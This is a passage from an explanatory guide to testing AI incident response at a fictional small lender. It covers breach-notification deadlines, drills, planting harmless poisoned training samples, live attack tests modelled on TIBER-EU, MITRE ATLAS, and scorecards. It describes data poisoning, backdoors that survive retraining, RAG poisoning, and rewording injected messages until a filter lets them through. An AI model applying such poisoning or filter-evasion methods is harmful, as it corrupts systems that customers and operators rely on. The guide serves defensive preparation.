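| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure law | Covered company, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred; making the payment | No date yet |

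The Article 73 dates reflect the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and to require reports only for high-risk breaches.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, and CISA has missed several target dates. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected start date. CISA estimated that the version it proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including financial services.

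Under that proposal, Calder would have to report only "substantial" incidents, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a significant disruption. A week without its lending systems would probably qualify, but links sent to 90 customers might not. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) notes that covered organisations would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. Calder plans to keep a case's conversations only until the case closes, which would be too short.

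Most of the other rows don't apply to Calder. The two state laws cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model like Calder's on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23, less than 1% of that. The AI Act treats the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but a support chat that explains repayment terms shouldn't fall under that heading. NIS2's banking sector consists of institutions that take deposits, which Calder doesn't do. (Banks in the EU report under DORA, a separate regulation for financial firms, with a first notice due within hours.)

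The remaining rules are the GDPR, which applies because of the Irish customers, and American rules that rarely mention AI. All 50 US states have breach notification laws. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule gives non-bank lenders 30 days to report that somebody has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers. Calder, with 90 customers, falls below that threshold, so a facilitator could raise the count to 600 in a later exercise and see whether the lawyer changes her answer. Listed companies must also tell investors within four business days of determining that an incident is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* predicts that this and several other duties will continue alongside CIRCIA.

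Legal deadlines are a poor guide to when customers need a warning. A borrower with a false link in her chat history could open it tonight, so Calder should warn her today even if the law allows weeks.

### Dating awareness

Notification deadlines that start when an organization becomes aware of a breach are easiest to apply when there is an obvious moment of discovery, such as a ransom note. In the scenario, sending a customer her own details isn't yet a breach of confidentiality, because the attacker receives them only if she opens the link. Calder can only estimate the probability that she did. If each customer opens the link with probability c, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n customers opened it is 1 − (1 − c)^n.

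| Time | Customers found who may have opened a link | Chance of a disclosure if c = 5% | Chance if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:30 p.m. | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | 40 | 87% | 33% |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | 90 | 99% | 60% |

If "aware" means that a disclosure is more likely than not, the 72 hours start on Wednesday afternoon if the higher rate is right and on Thursday morning if the lower one is. Nobody at Calder knows which is right. The difference here is only 18 hours, but it could be weeks if the evidence were a slow rise in odd answers.

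None of these laws sets the required certainty as a percentage. Under European Data Protection Board guidance, an organisation is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first but expects it to start promptly. Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE* describes CIRCIA's test as a reasonable belief based on facts, which is less than a confirmed conclusion but still takes some investigation to reach. If a detector flags 2,223 transcripts, of which perhaps one in ten is poisoned, Calder has a duty to investigate further. Once a reviewer has read 50 of them and recognised several planted ones, Calder probably has a reasonable belief.

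Often the team can replace the estimate with a fact. When Calder warns the 40 customers, it can ask whether they opened the link, and one "yes" makes the estimate unnecessary. It shouldn't put off asking in order to delay the start of the notification period, because a regulator can ask why nobody called the customers on Wednesday.

Where no such check exists, Calder should count from the earliest time that a reasonable outsider might choose. In the scenario, that could be Wednesday at 10 a.m. The GDPR report would then be due by Saturday at 10 a.m., so the lawyer should send it on Friday. The GDPR allows an organisation to supply details in phases, and a first report can say that the number of people affected is unknown. An unnecessary report takes some work and may prompt a few questions from the authority, but a late one can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover,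 whichever is higher.

The timed log matters because the evidence will look much more conclusive afterwards than it did at the time. Each entry should record what the team knew, how likely it thought a breach was and who made that judgement. The log also protects an engineer who shuts down the chat when a breach seems only 8% likely, as Calder's rules allow, because an investigator might otherwise take the shutdown as proof that Calder already knew of a breach.

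### Sharing when no law requires it

At the end of the scenario, the team should also decide whether to notify anyone it isn't required to notify. Other lenders may be receiving similar conversations from the same accounts, and the web addresses and the style of the planted transcripts would help them search for those conversations. Calder can share both without revealing customers' details.

CISA accepts voluntary reports and updated its form on 9 November 2026. The form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so that the agency can connect related incidents. ATT&CK mostly covers attacks on ordinary computers and networks, and MITRE lists attacks on AI in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, so Calder may have to explain the poisoning in its own words.

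Reporting to CISA may not warn other lenders quickly. In the CyberScoop opinion piece *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security official at the security vendor Tanium, writes that company reports have often taken weeks or months to reach key federal partners. He gives no figures for the delays. He adds that after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, many firms feared that sharing details would lead to regulatory trouble or expose their data. Calder could report to CISA and phone the security teams of a few other lenders the same day, once its lawyer has checked what legal protection covers each disclosure.

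### How often to run one

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with varied scenarios and people from several departments, but offers no evidence for that interval. At Calder, one 90-minute session might take 48 hours of work: 15 for the ten people in the room, 23 to prepare and 10 to follow up. At $100 an hour, four sessions cost about $19,000 a year. By the earlier estimate, a real attack at night costs Calder $18,000 an hour, so the programme pays for itself if it prevents slightly more than an hour of hesitation a year during such attacks.

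The stronger objection to quarterly exercises is that participants learn to expect the scenario. A team that practises on a poisoned model every three months will suspect poisoning at the first complaint, and will make decisions faster without improving its judgement. Changing the target helps, but if Calder rotates among training data, the inference pipeline and the model interface, it will test each only once every nine months, or once every 39 or so new models.

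Some exercises should also end without an attacker, since most AI incidents on record were unintentional. The same complaint about a strange link could turn out to come from an old partner website that a clerk mentioned in good faith. The team should then restore the service and notify nobody, which may be hard if it has rehearsed only attacks.

Calder could reasonably run two full sessions a year and two half-hour sessions in which only the commander, deputy, service owner and lawyer practice a single decision. Each short session would cost about $1,000, and the full schedule would cost less than $12,000 a year and still meet CoSAI's interval. Calder should add a session whenever the chat gains a tool that can change loan records or a new person takes over as commander or deputy.

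## Hands-on drills and live attack tests

Drills can check claims that went unverified in a tabletop exercise, such as "the rollback takes an hour". CoSAI recommends drills in log analysis, containment and recovery and tells teams to measure their response times, but it sets no time limits or pass conditions. Calder has to choose its own, and the ones below are illustrative.

### Five drills

| Drill | Set-up | Task | Time limit | Pass condition | Typical failure |
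|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a request | A customer's name, a date 60 days ago and a rough account of the answer | Recover the full exchange and replay it | 2 hours | Model, system prompt, settings, documents and tool calls match the organiser's copy | The log names a help note, but only today's text of it survives |
| Trace a file | The name of a training file from week 20, given in week 31 | List every model version that descends from it | 30 minutes | No version is missing, including any outside the weekly series | The list covers only the weekly models |
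| Roll back a model | Four live servers running this week's model | Return all four to the version from four weeks ago | 1 hour | The engineer proves which model each server has loaded | One server still runs the new model |
| Revoke a key | A drill key that the organiser has put in six systems | Cut it off and replace it | 15 minutes to cut it off, 2 hours in all | The old key and every pass issued from it fail; all six systems still work next morning | A temporary pass outlives the key |
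| Restore the document store | An empty server and a snapshot from a given date | Bring back the documents and their embeddings | 1 hour | Every document matches its hash, and saved test questions fetch the same documents as before | The embeddings don't match the search software |

The organiser needs an answer key that doesn't come from the records under test. She can ask the chat a question 60 days before the first drill and save the answer, along with the documents in the store and the settings in force at the time. Calder seals prompts and answers after 30 days, so the drill also tests whether two authorised people can unseal them.

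The replayed answer may differ from the original even if the reconstruction is perfect, because answers vary. A better check is to feed the original answer to the restored model and read the probability it assigns to each token. If the original answer quoted a fee of $40, the model might give that figure a probability of 90% with the right documents. If the engineer has restored a newer help note that says $55, the probability will be close to zero.

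The manifests list the 12 weekly models from week 20 to week 31, but tracing the file may also require finding models derived from them. For example, an engineer may have copied the week 25 model as the starting point for an experiment, and the collections department may now be using the result. The organiser should create a derived model like this before the drill and see whether anyone finds it.

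In the rollback drill, the engineer should confirm the rollback on the servers themselves, because the registry only shows which version they are supposed to run. She should restart each server from a file whose hashes match the manifest, then send it a fixed set of prompts and compare the token probabilities with those Calder recorded when it released the model, allowing for tiny differences between machines. She has to contact each server directly. If the gateway picks one of the four at random, ten requests through it have a 5.6% chance of missing any particular server.

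Cline's staff deleted the wrong key and then trusted a management page, so they would have failed the fourth drill as soon as the organiser tried the old key. The drill includes a check the following morning because a nightly job that depends on the key won't fail until it runs. The drill key should give access only to test data, in case somebody loses track of it.

The typical failure in the last drill is hard to see because the search still runs without an error. Two versions of the embedding software can turn the same sentence into completely different numbers, and if both produce lists of the same length, the search fetches irrelevant documents. With 200 saved questions and five documents for each, the engineer has 1,000 results to compare. The organiser should also withdraw one harmless note after the snapshot date and check that the restore doesn't bring it back, because a careless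 restore would bring back a poisoned note in the same way.

Whoever is on call should do the drill, using their own account and without help from the person who wrote the procedure. If every drill finishes within its time limit, all five take at most six and a half hours, so Calder can run them all in a working day.

### Planting harmless samples

None of these drills tests whether the team could find poisoned training data. Testing that in the real pipeline would be reckless, because each weekly model starts from the previous one and would inherit the effects of the test samples. The organiser therefore builds a copy of the pipeline, with its own storage, model registry and credentials, and plants the samples there.

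The samples should teach the model something harmless, such as ending its answer with the word "marigold" whenever a customer mentions an invented repayment plan. The organiser needs a way to identify the samples, but a visible mark would let somebody find them all with one search. She can instead record the hash of each sample both before and after the cleaning job, because the job changes the text. The production pipeline can then reject any transcript whose hash is on her list. The copy also signs its models with a test key that production servers don't trust, so they won't load one by mistake.

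A test that takes less effort is to plant known-bad samples that a working data filter should catch. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this canary testing and point out that if the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. Calder could run it every week in the copy. But it tests only the filter, whereas the full exercise tests what people do after an alarm.

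Suppose the organiser plants 250 samples among 200,000 transcripts and trains two models on the full set, a weekly support model and a smaller one for the collections department. She tells the team only that a customer has complained about an odd word. The team finds 240 of the 250 samples and withdraws the support model, but never discovers that the collections model used the same data. It has found 96% of the samples and 50% of the affected models.

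The missed version matters more than the ten missed samples. It was already trained on all 250, and in a real attack it would keep answering customers. If it handled 100,000 requests a day and gave a false account number in one answer out of 200, 500 more customers would receive that number each day after the team had declared the incident over. The harm would be greater if the missed version were the fallback, because the team would then move every customer to a poisoned model.

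The ten missed samples, by contrast, do no harm until somebody trains on them again. Dropping the whole week's transcripts would remove them without Calder having to find them. Ten might be too few to create the behaviour, though Calder shouldn't count on that.

The exception is when the missed samples have something in common. If the team found the 240 that came through the support chat but missed the ten that came through a partner's data feed, it has overlooked a route that an attacker could use again. The organiser should vary the routes and the wording, and count the finds separately for each. If all 250 are near-copies, one lucky search will find them all and the result will mean little. She should also count the clean transcripts that the team threw away, since a team could score 250 out of 250 by deleting everything.

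For an automatic filter, the 96% is the share of poisoned samples it stops, so an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to send 6,250 in a week. That is about 3% of Calder's transcripts, or nearly 900 conversations a day, which somebody ought to notice. A developer that trains on much of the web has less protection. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. The attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is less than 0.0003% of the data. Both calculations assume that the attacker can't predict which samples will get through and send only those.

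### How European banks do it

Teams are told when a drill starts, whereas a live attack test also shows whether they notice an attack. The most established model for such tests is TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank (ECB) framework for testing banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made these tests compulsory for many large banks. Significant institutions must undergo one at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

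A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Outside specialists study who might attack the bank and how, then propose scenarios, and the control team's leader chooses at least three. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) asks that one threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one confidentiality. Testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge, trying to reach agreed targets known as flags. Afterwards both sides replay the attack together and run a joint exercise on the weaknesses they found and on anything the testers couldn't try. This is often called purple teaming, because it mixes the attackers' "red team" with the defenders' "blue team".

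Calder is far too small to need all of this, but it can adapt most of it.

| | European banks | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Critical functions on live systems; at least three scenarios | Live chat and gateway, plus a copy of the training pipeline; one scenario |
| Permission | The bank's management and a public authority approve the scope | Written approval from management and the owner of every system, including suppliers' systems |
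| Who knows | The control team, management, the authority and those carrying out the test | Everyone at the first test; later only the referee and two managers |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | Two weeks |
| Who can stop it | The leader of the control team | A referee, reachable by phone at any hour |
| Comparing notes | Within 10 weeks | Within one week |

The largest difference is scope. A bank can test on live systems because it can usually restore a server or a database, and the ECB tells banks to check their backups before they start. Calder can't take a sample back out of a trained model, so poisoning tests have to stay in the copy. Its models also change faster than a bank's core systems. A 12-week test would span a dozen models, and Calder would release about 156 in three years.

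The practice of giving testers a "leg-up" carries over especially well. If testers get stuck, the control team may give them network access or information to reach the next stage, and records that it did so. This helps make up for the limited time in the testers' contract, since real attackers may have months to prepare. Calder could give its testers a partner's API key on the first morning. It wouldn't learn how hard the key is to steal, but it would find out much sooner what the incident response team does once somebody has it.

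### Secrecy, the referee and comparing notes

The European Commission insists on secrecy because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. An announced test can therefore show how well people respond, but not whether they would have noticed the attack. Calder should still announce its first test, because the organisers will make mistakes, and these are less dangerous when everybody knows a test is under way.

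When a test is secret, defenders acting in good faith can do real damage. The European Commission lists the defenders' own actions among the risks that a control team must assess. Calder's on-call engineer, for example, may close the chat on an 8% suspicion. Calder should accept an hour's closure, since it wants to observe that decision, but it shouldn't let the engineer cut off a partner's key at noon because of an attack that isn't real.

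A referee has to draw that line while the test is running. The referee should not belong to the response team or the testers, and should be senior enough to hear of a serious incident before anyone calls the police or a regulator. The ECB puts members of the control team at the top of the escalation chain for this reason. The written plan should list the conditions for stopping the test. For Calder, these might be a real customer receiving a test answer, a tester touching a system outside the scope, or a real attack beginning.

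The referee needs a live log of everything the testers do so that she can recognise a real attack. If an alert matches nothing in the log, she should stop the test and tell the response team that the alert is real. The team should treat every alert as real until she says otherwise. Without that rule, someone may mistake a real attack during the test season for part of the test.

The testers' log is even more useful after the exercise. Suppose it shows 14 tool calls through a stolen key between 10:00 and 11:30, while the defenders' notes begin with an alert at 11:10 and mention five calls. The two sides go through the other nine one by one. Perhaps the gateway never recorded four, three were recorded but set off no alert, and two set off alerts that nobody read. These three failures need different repairs, and a report that gave only the 70-minute detection time would omit them all.

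The joint session is also the best time to try variations of an attack. If the defenders' filter stopped one injected message, the testers can reword it 20 times while the defenders watch which versions get through. An afternoon of this will teach the engineers more than another secret test with the same message.

### Choosing attacks with MITRE ATLAS

European banks pay specialists to work out who might attack them. A smaller company can start with ATLAS, a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they do it). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) credited one project with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and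 more than 20 case studies to the catalogue.

Nobody can test all of these, but ATLAS can help a team choose. It gives each technique a maturity label that reflects the evidence behind it. The label "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A team that can afford only one test a year should probably start with techniques that real attackers have used. It can also look for chokepoints, the steps that many attacks depend on. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that somebody slipped into Cline's tool, mapped them to ATLAS and picked out techniques that the attackers relied on. If six of eight plausible attacks on Calder need the chat to call a tool on a stranger's instructions, the team can learn something about all six by testing that step.

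ATLAS is equally useful for finding gaps. The team lists the techniques that could work against its own system and records what it has for each. The invented entries below show how Calder's list might begin. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is the technical name for what Calder's chat does with its document store.

| ATLAS technique | Do the logs show it? | Does it raise an alert? | Last live test |
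|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Yes | Known wordings only | March |
| RAG Poisoning | Yes | No | Never |
| Poison Training Data | Yes | Weekly scan | In the copy, June |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Partly | If a hash doesn't match | Never |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Yes | No | Never |

RAG poisoning looks like the best choice for the next test. It raises no alert, one bad note can reach thousands of customers, and testers can imitate it safely with an accurate but unusually worded note. API exfiltration, which includes model extraction, is less urgent because anyone can download Calder's base model.

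A full table can make Calder seem better prepared than it is. The March prompt injection test covered only the messages that the testers tried, and an attacker can write others. ATLAS also contains only publicly reported attacks, so Calder should add its own near misses. The team also needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, for the conventional parts of an attack, such as stolen cloud credentials. The gap between the two catalogues is narrowing, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in the ATT&CK version of 13 October 2026.

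### A proposal for government-funded exercises

Few companies can hire testers as good as a foreign intelligence service. In a June 2026 paper, Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay for regular attack exercises at the companies that develop the most advanced models. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command.

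Someone attacking a model's integrity usually breaks into the company's systems first, then uses that access to corrupt the model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that very few teams are expert at both steps, so they propose splitting the exercise. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Private firms that specialise in machine learning would start with an agreed level of access and try to sabotage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

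The second group would work on separate test infrastructure, with isolated computers and a replica of the training pipeline, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. The testers would start with advantages such as full access and knowledge of the defences, and would lose some of these in each round. The round in which the defenders first detect and block the attack shows roughly how much protection a developer needs. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

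Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that test infrastructure is realistic enough, and they are unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data at all. The poison has to survive all the later training, so nobody knows whether an attack has worked until the model is finished. If it has worked and the developer can't remove the poison, the developer may have to start training again, at a cost they call catastrophic.

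Hu and colleagues measured how well a backdoor survived clean training, and their experiments suggest a partial solution. A developer could plant a harmless behaviour in a small model in the same way and ask its response team to find it, though the result might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. Calder doesn't pre-train anything, but it can plant a harmless behaviour in a copy of the publisher's weights, run its usual weekly training on top and see whether anyone notices. Each run costs $300, so Calder can afford to do this every few months.

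Splitting the exercise has another drawback, which matters more for response teams. In a real attack, the break-in may leave the only early warning, and the team has to connect an odd login in May with a strange answer in July. Two separate exercises don't test whether the team can do that. A company that has done both should follow them with one that runs from the login to the strange answer, even if the referee has to help the testers along the way.

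Companies that want to hire testers also lack an agreed standard for the work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. Specifications for top-tier attack testing came second for cost-effectiveness, and incident response playbooks third. Neither made the top ten for importance, so the ranking supports them only as good value for money. The paper discloses that some of its researchers work for Irregular, which sells attack tests.

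### When a test causes an incident

Test data can reach production even if the organiser has built a separate copy. An engineer who is short of transcripts may find the test folder and add it to the weekly training set. The list of hashes should block this, but it needs testing, so before the exercise the organiser should submit one marked transcript to the production pipeline and confirm that the pipeline rejects it. Planted help notes carry more risk, because a live test of the document store has to use the real one. Each note should have an expiry date and be harmless if a customer reads it. When the test ends, the organiser has to delete every remaining copy, as the team would after a real poisoning, and keep that week's chat transcripts out of the training set.

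Data can also leak to the testers. If the copy of the pipeline contains real transcripts, they can read what borrowers have told Calder about their debts and illnesses. The organiser should use invented conversations where possible and otherwise apply the production access rules.

Test systems connected to the live internet can harm people who never agreed to take part, as OpenAI's evaluation did at Hugging Face. The danger is greatest when the testers use AI agents, which can try thousands of things before anybody reads the log. Calder should block all outgoing connections from the test network and then try to reach an outside address from inside it, because a rule that looks right on the settings page may not work. If the scenario includes a fake supplier whose web address belongs to a real company, an agent that gets out will attack that company. Calder can avoid this by using addresses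 ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

Finally, testers can leave behind access that a real intruder could use. The European Commission requires them to remove their backdoors and other malware, delete the passwords they collected, and use kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. The ECB advises that this clean-up ideally wait until after the replay and the joint exercise. Waiting helps both sides retrace the attack, but the replay can take place up to ten weeks after the test, and an intruder could find the remaining access in the meantime. Calder should close the testers' access on the last day, keep snapshots for the replay, and issue new credentials if it needs to repeat a step.

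Calder also shouldn't rely on the testers' own list of what they created, because anything they forgot will be missing from it. An engineer should compare the list with the change log for the whole test period, looking for accounts, keys and permissions that nobody can explain. Then she should try every credential from the test herself. If even one still works, the test has left Calder less secure than it was before.

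## Scoring the results and judging whether the team is ready

After a year of drills and live tests, Calder will have dozens of recorded times and counts, and a manager will have to decide whether the team is ready. Two people can read the same log and report different times, so the organiser should define each measure before the first test. She should also expect people to find ways to raise their scores without improving the response.

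### Seven measures and how to game them

| Measure | How to count it | How a team could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful act until a person treats it as a possible incident | Start the clock at the first alert | Take the start from the testers' log |
| Time to decide | From then until somebody with authority orders containment | Record the moment of recognition late | Report the total time as well |
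| Time to contain | From the order until the last harmful act | Stop the clock when somebody presses the switch | Repeat the attack until it fails on every route |
| Time to restore | From containment until normal service runs on a system that has passed its tests | Call the fallback "normal service", or skip the tests | Define normal service in advance |
| Share of affected items found | Separately for files, model versions and customers | Flag everything | Count the clean items lost |
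| Wrong shutdowns | Shutdowns that the team's own rules didn't justify | Never shut anything down | Count late and missed shutdowns too |
| Facts missing from the notification | Required facts that the team knew but left out | Guess, or write "under investigation" everywhere | Compare the report with the timed log, and count wrong facts |

Unnecessary shutdowns are the easiest to misjudge. Calder's rule lets the on-call engineer close the chat at night when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 8%. If she closed it at exactly that level every time, about 23 of every 25 closures would be unnecessary, even though she had followed the rule. An assessor should therefore ask what she knew when she acted, and whether a team with no unnecessary shutdowns is waiting too long.

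Calder can score the notification against the six facts the GDPR requires in a report to the authority: what happened, roughly how many people it affected, roughly how many records it affected, whom to contact, the likely consequences, and what the company is doing about it. "Number unknown" is an acceptable entry if the log shows that nobody knew the number yet.

Scores from two tests are comparable only if both teams faced the same problem. Because a model's answers vary, one team may see a planted behaviour in its third replay while another does not see it in 50. The organiser can prevent this by recording a set of answers before the test and giving it to both teams.

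### What a 40-minute wait costs

Managers can better judge the seriousness of a delay when it is converted from minutes into customers affected. Calder's 2 million requests a day average about 1,389 a minute. If the engineer waits 40 minutes for permission to close the chat, about 55,600 requests go through. If one answer in 200 contains the false account number, about 278 customers receive it. At the lower night-time rate of 18,000 requests an hour, the same wait would affect 60 customers.

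The same sum shows which stage to shorten first. Suppose the team takes 70 minutes to detect a daytime attack, 40 to decide how to respond and 10 to contain it.

| Stage | Minutes | Requests | Customers who receive the false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 70 | 97,200 | 486 |
| Decide | 40 | 55,600 | 278 |
| Contain | 10 | 13,900 | 69 |

Slow detection does the most damage, but shortening it may take months of work on logs and alerts. Calder could cut the decision time to five minutes by signing a page of pre-approved limits, which would spare 243 customers. A faster switch would spare at most 69. Time to restore doesn't belong in this table, because closing the chat stops the false answers. Calder estimates that keeping it closed costs $1,500 an hour at night.

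Calder should report the mean and the longest time as well as the median. If five decisions took 4, 5, 5, 6 and 180 minutes, the median is 5 minutes and the mean is 40. If traffic was steady, the slowest decision caused 90% of the exposure, which the median alone would not show.

### A one-page scorecard

The scorecard below shows illustrative results for Calder in mid-August 2026. A task is "essential" if nobody has another way to get the same result and its failure would mean that customers keep being harmed or the service can't safely return.

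| Task | Essential | Limit | Latest result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a planted attack | Yes | 2 hours | 70 minutes | Live test, March |
| Order containment | Yes | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | Live test, March |
| Stop the harm on every route | Yes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | Live test, March |
| Keep the evidence | Yes | Nothing lost | Nothing lost | Live test, March |
| Find every affected model version | Yes | All | 13 of 13 | Drill, August |
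| Roll back every server | Yes | 4 of 4 in 1 hour | **3 of 4** | Drill, August |
| Cut off a stolen key | Yes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes | Drill, August |
| Find planted samples | No | 90%, losing under 5% of clean data | 96%, losing 2% | Test in the copy, June |
| Avoid unjustified shutdowns | No | None | None | All tests |
| Complete the first notification | No | 6 facts | 5 of 6 | Tabletop, July |

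**Verdict: not ready for an attack that requires a rollback.**

If Calder gave partial credit and averaged the ten rows, it would score 96%. But the fourth server handles a quarter of the traffic, or 500,000 requests a day. If the model on it were poisoned, it would give out the false number about 2,500 times a day after Calder had told everyone that the problem was over. None of the other nine results would make those errors less frequent. By contrast, the lawyer can supply the fact missing from the notification in a follow-up report.

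Average scores are misleading even when no task fails outright, because a response succeeds only if all its essential tasks do. If each of the seven essential tasks succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the average is 95%, but all seven will succeed only 70% of the time.

A strict rule could also fail a good team for one slow afternoon, and a manager who fears that may set limits so loose that nobody can miss them. Calder should keep the list of essential tasks short and, before the test, set each time limit according to the harm a delay would cause. Giving a separate verdict for each kind of attack also helps. Calder doesn't need a rollback to deal with a stolen API key, so the failed rollback drill doesn't count against its readiness for that attack.

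### How little five passes prove

If the engineers fix the rollback and then pass five drills out of five, the formula used earlier for repaired attacks gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the procedure's failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A team that fails 20% of rollbacks would still pass all five drills about a third of the time.

Calder would need 29 passes without a failure to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%. The count has to include every attempt. If people can repeat a failed drill and record only the best result, a procedure that fails 45% of the time will produce a pass within three attempts 91% of the time. The count starts again when the team changes the procedure, because the earlier passes were for the old version.

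Few companies will run 29 full drills, but other evidence can support the judgement.

Calder can automate part of the test. Before each weekly release, a script could return one server to the previous model, check the result and move it forward again. A year without a failure would give 52 passes and an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to the software, so Calder still needs drills to test whether an engineer can wake up, log in and choose the right version.

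The margin by which the team beats the time limit also matters. Five rollbacks that took between 29 and 36 minutes, against a limit of 60, are more reassuring than five that took between 52 and 59, although both count as five passes in the formula. But a good margin protects only against ordinary slowness, not against problems like the single missing package that caused most of the delay in Calder's first drill.

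Removing a cause of failure can be more useful than passing the test again. If the registry now refuses to delete any package that a saved model needs, that failure shouldn't happen again, and an engineer can check the rule by trying to delete one. The organiser should also vary the people and conditions, because five passes by the same engineer on quiet mornings don't show whether her seven colleagues would pass. Five passes by different people, one of them at night and one with the commander unreachable, cover much more of what could go wrong.

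### Questionnaires and readiness surveys

Drills are expensive, and many companies rely on maturity questionnaires, in which they rate their own practices. The best argument for questionnaires is their breadth, since Calder could answer 100 questions in an afternoon and send the same list to 20 suppliers that would never let it test them. A "no" is believable because few people invent weaknesses, but a "yes" is weaker evidence, because the person who ticks "we can roll back a model" may be thinking of the written procedure or of a drill from two years ago.

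Readiness surveys are questionnaires on a larger scale and share this weakness. SC Media reports that in a survey by the security company Sygnia, 73% of respondents said their organisations wouldn't be "fully ready" for a serious cyber incident, and 89% cited limited involvement by executives or the board. CrowdStrike also concluded from a survey that most organisations weren't prepared. Both companies sell incident response services. Their surveys covered cyber incidents in general, so they don't measure readiness for poisoned data or prompt injection.

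"Fully ready" is also a high bar, so a careful security chief with a good team might say no while an overconfident one with an untested plan says yes. The experts SC Media interviewed disagreed about the cause of the 73%. Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust blamed the practice of investigating an incident before containing it. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs blamed executives who leave the plan to the security team. Both explanations are plausible. A self-rating can't show which is right, but an exercise could, because an observer would see whether the team lost time investigating or waiting for an executive.

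The World Economic Forum's 2025 cybersecurity outlook, cited by Gekker and colleagues, includes survey results more specific to AI. In it, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. The question was about deployment rather than incident response, but a company that never checked a tool before deploying it has probably not practised shutting it down.

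### What a certificate would cover

An outside certifier examines evidence instead of taking the company's word. This helps customers most, because one audit can reassure thousands who could never test the company themselves. How much they should rely on the certificate depends on how strict its standard is, and the standards for AI incident response are still loose.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, better known as EN 304 223, is the clearest European example. The current version, V2.1.1, dates from December 2025, and European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. It classes companies that adapt a model as developers and those that run one as system operators, so Calder is both.

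The wording matters because "shall" marks a requirement in such standards and "should" only a recommendation.

- Developers and operators shall "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system.
- Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems.
- Operators should ensure that they can restore a known good state.
- Developers and operators should use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems.
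- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

ETSI doesn't specify how to test the two plans, how often, or what counts as a pass. A lenient assessor might accept one tabletop exercise from two years ago. Because restoring a known good state is only a recommendation, Calder could fail its rollback drill and still conform. An assessor can be stricter, and ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against the standard. A customer who relies on a certificate should ask to see the test record for the recovery plan.

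NIST's equivalent isn't finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, IR 8596) applies the outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is an "initial preliminary draft" from 16 December 2025, and its comment period closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by November.

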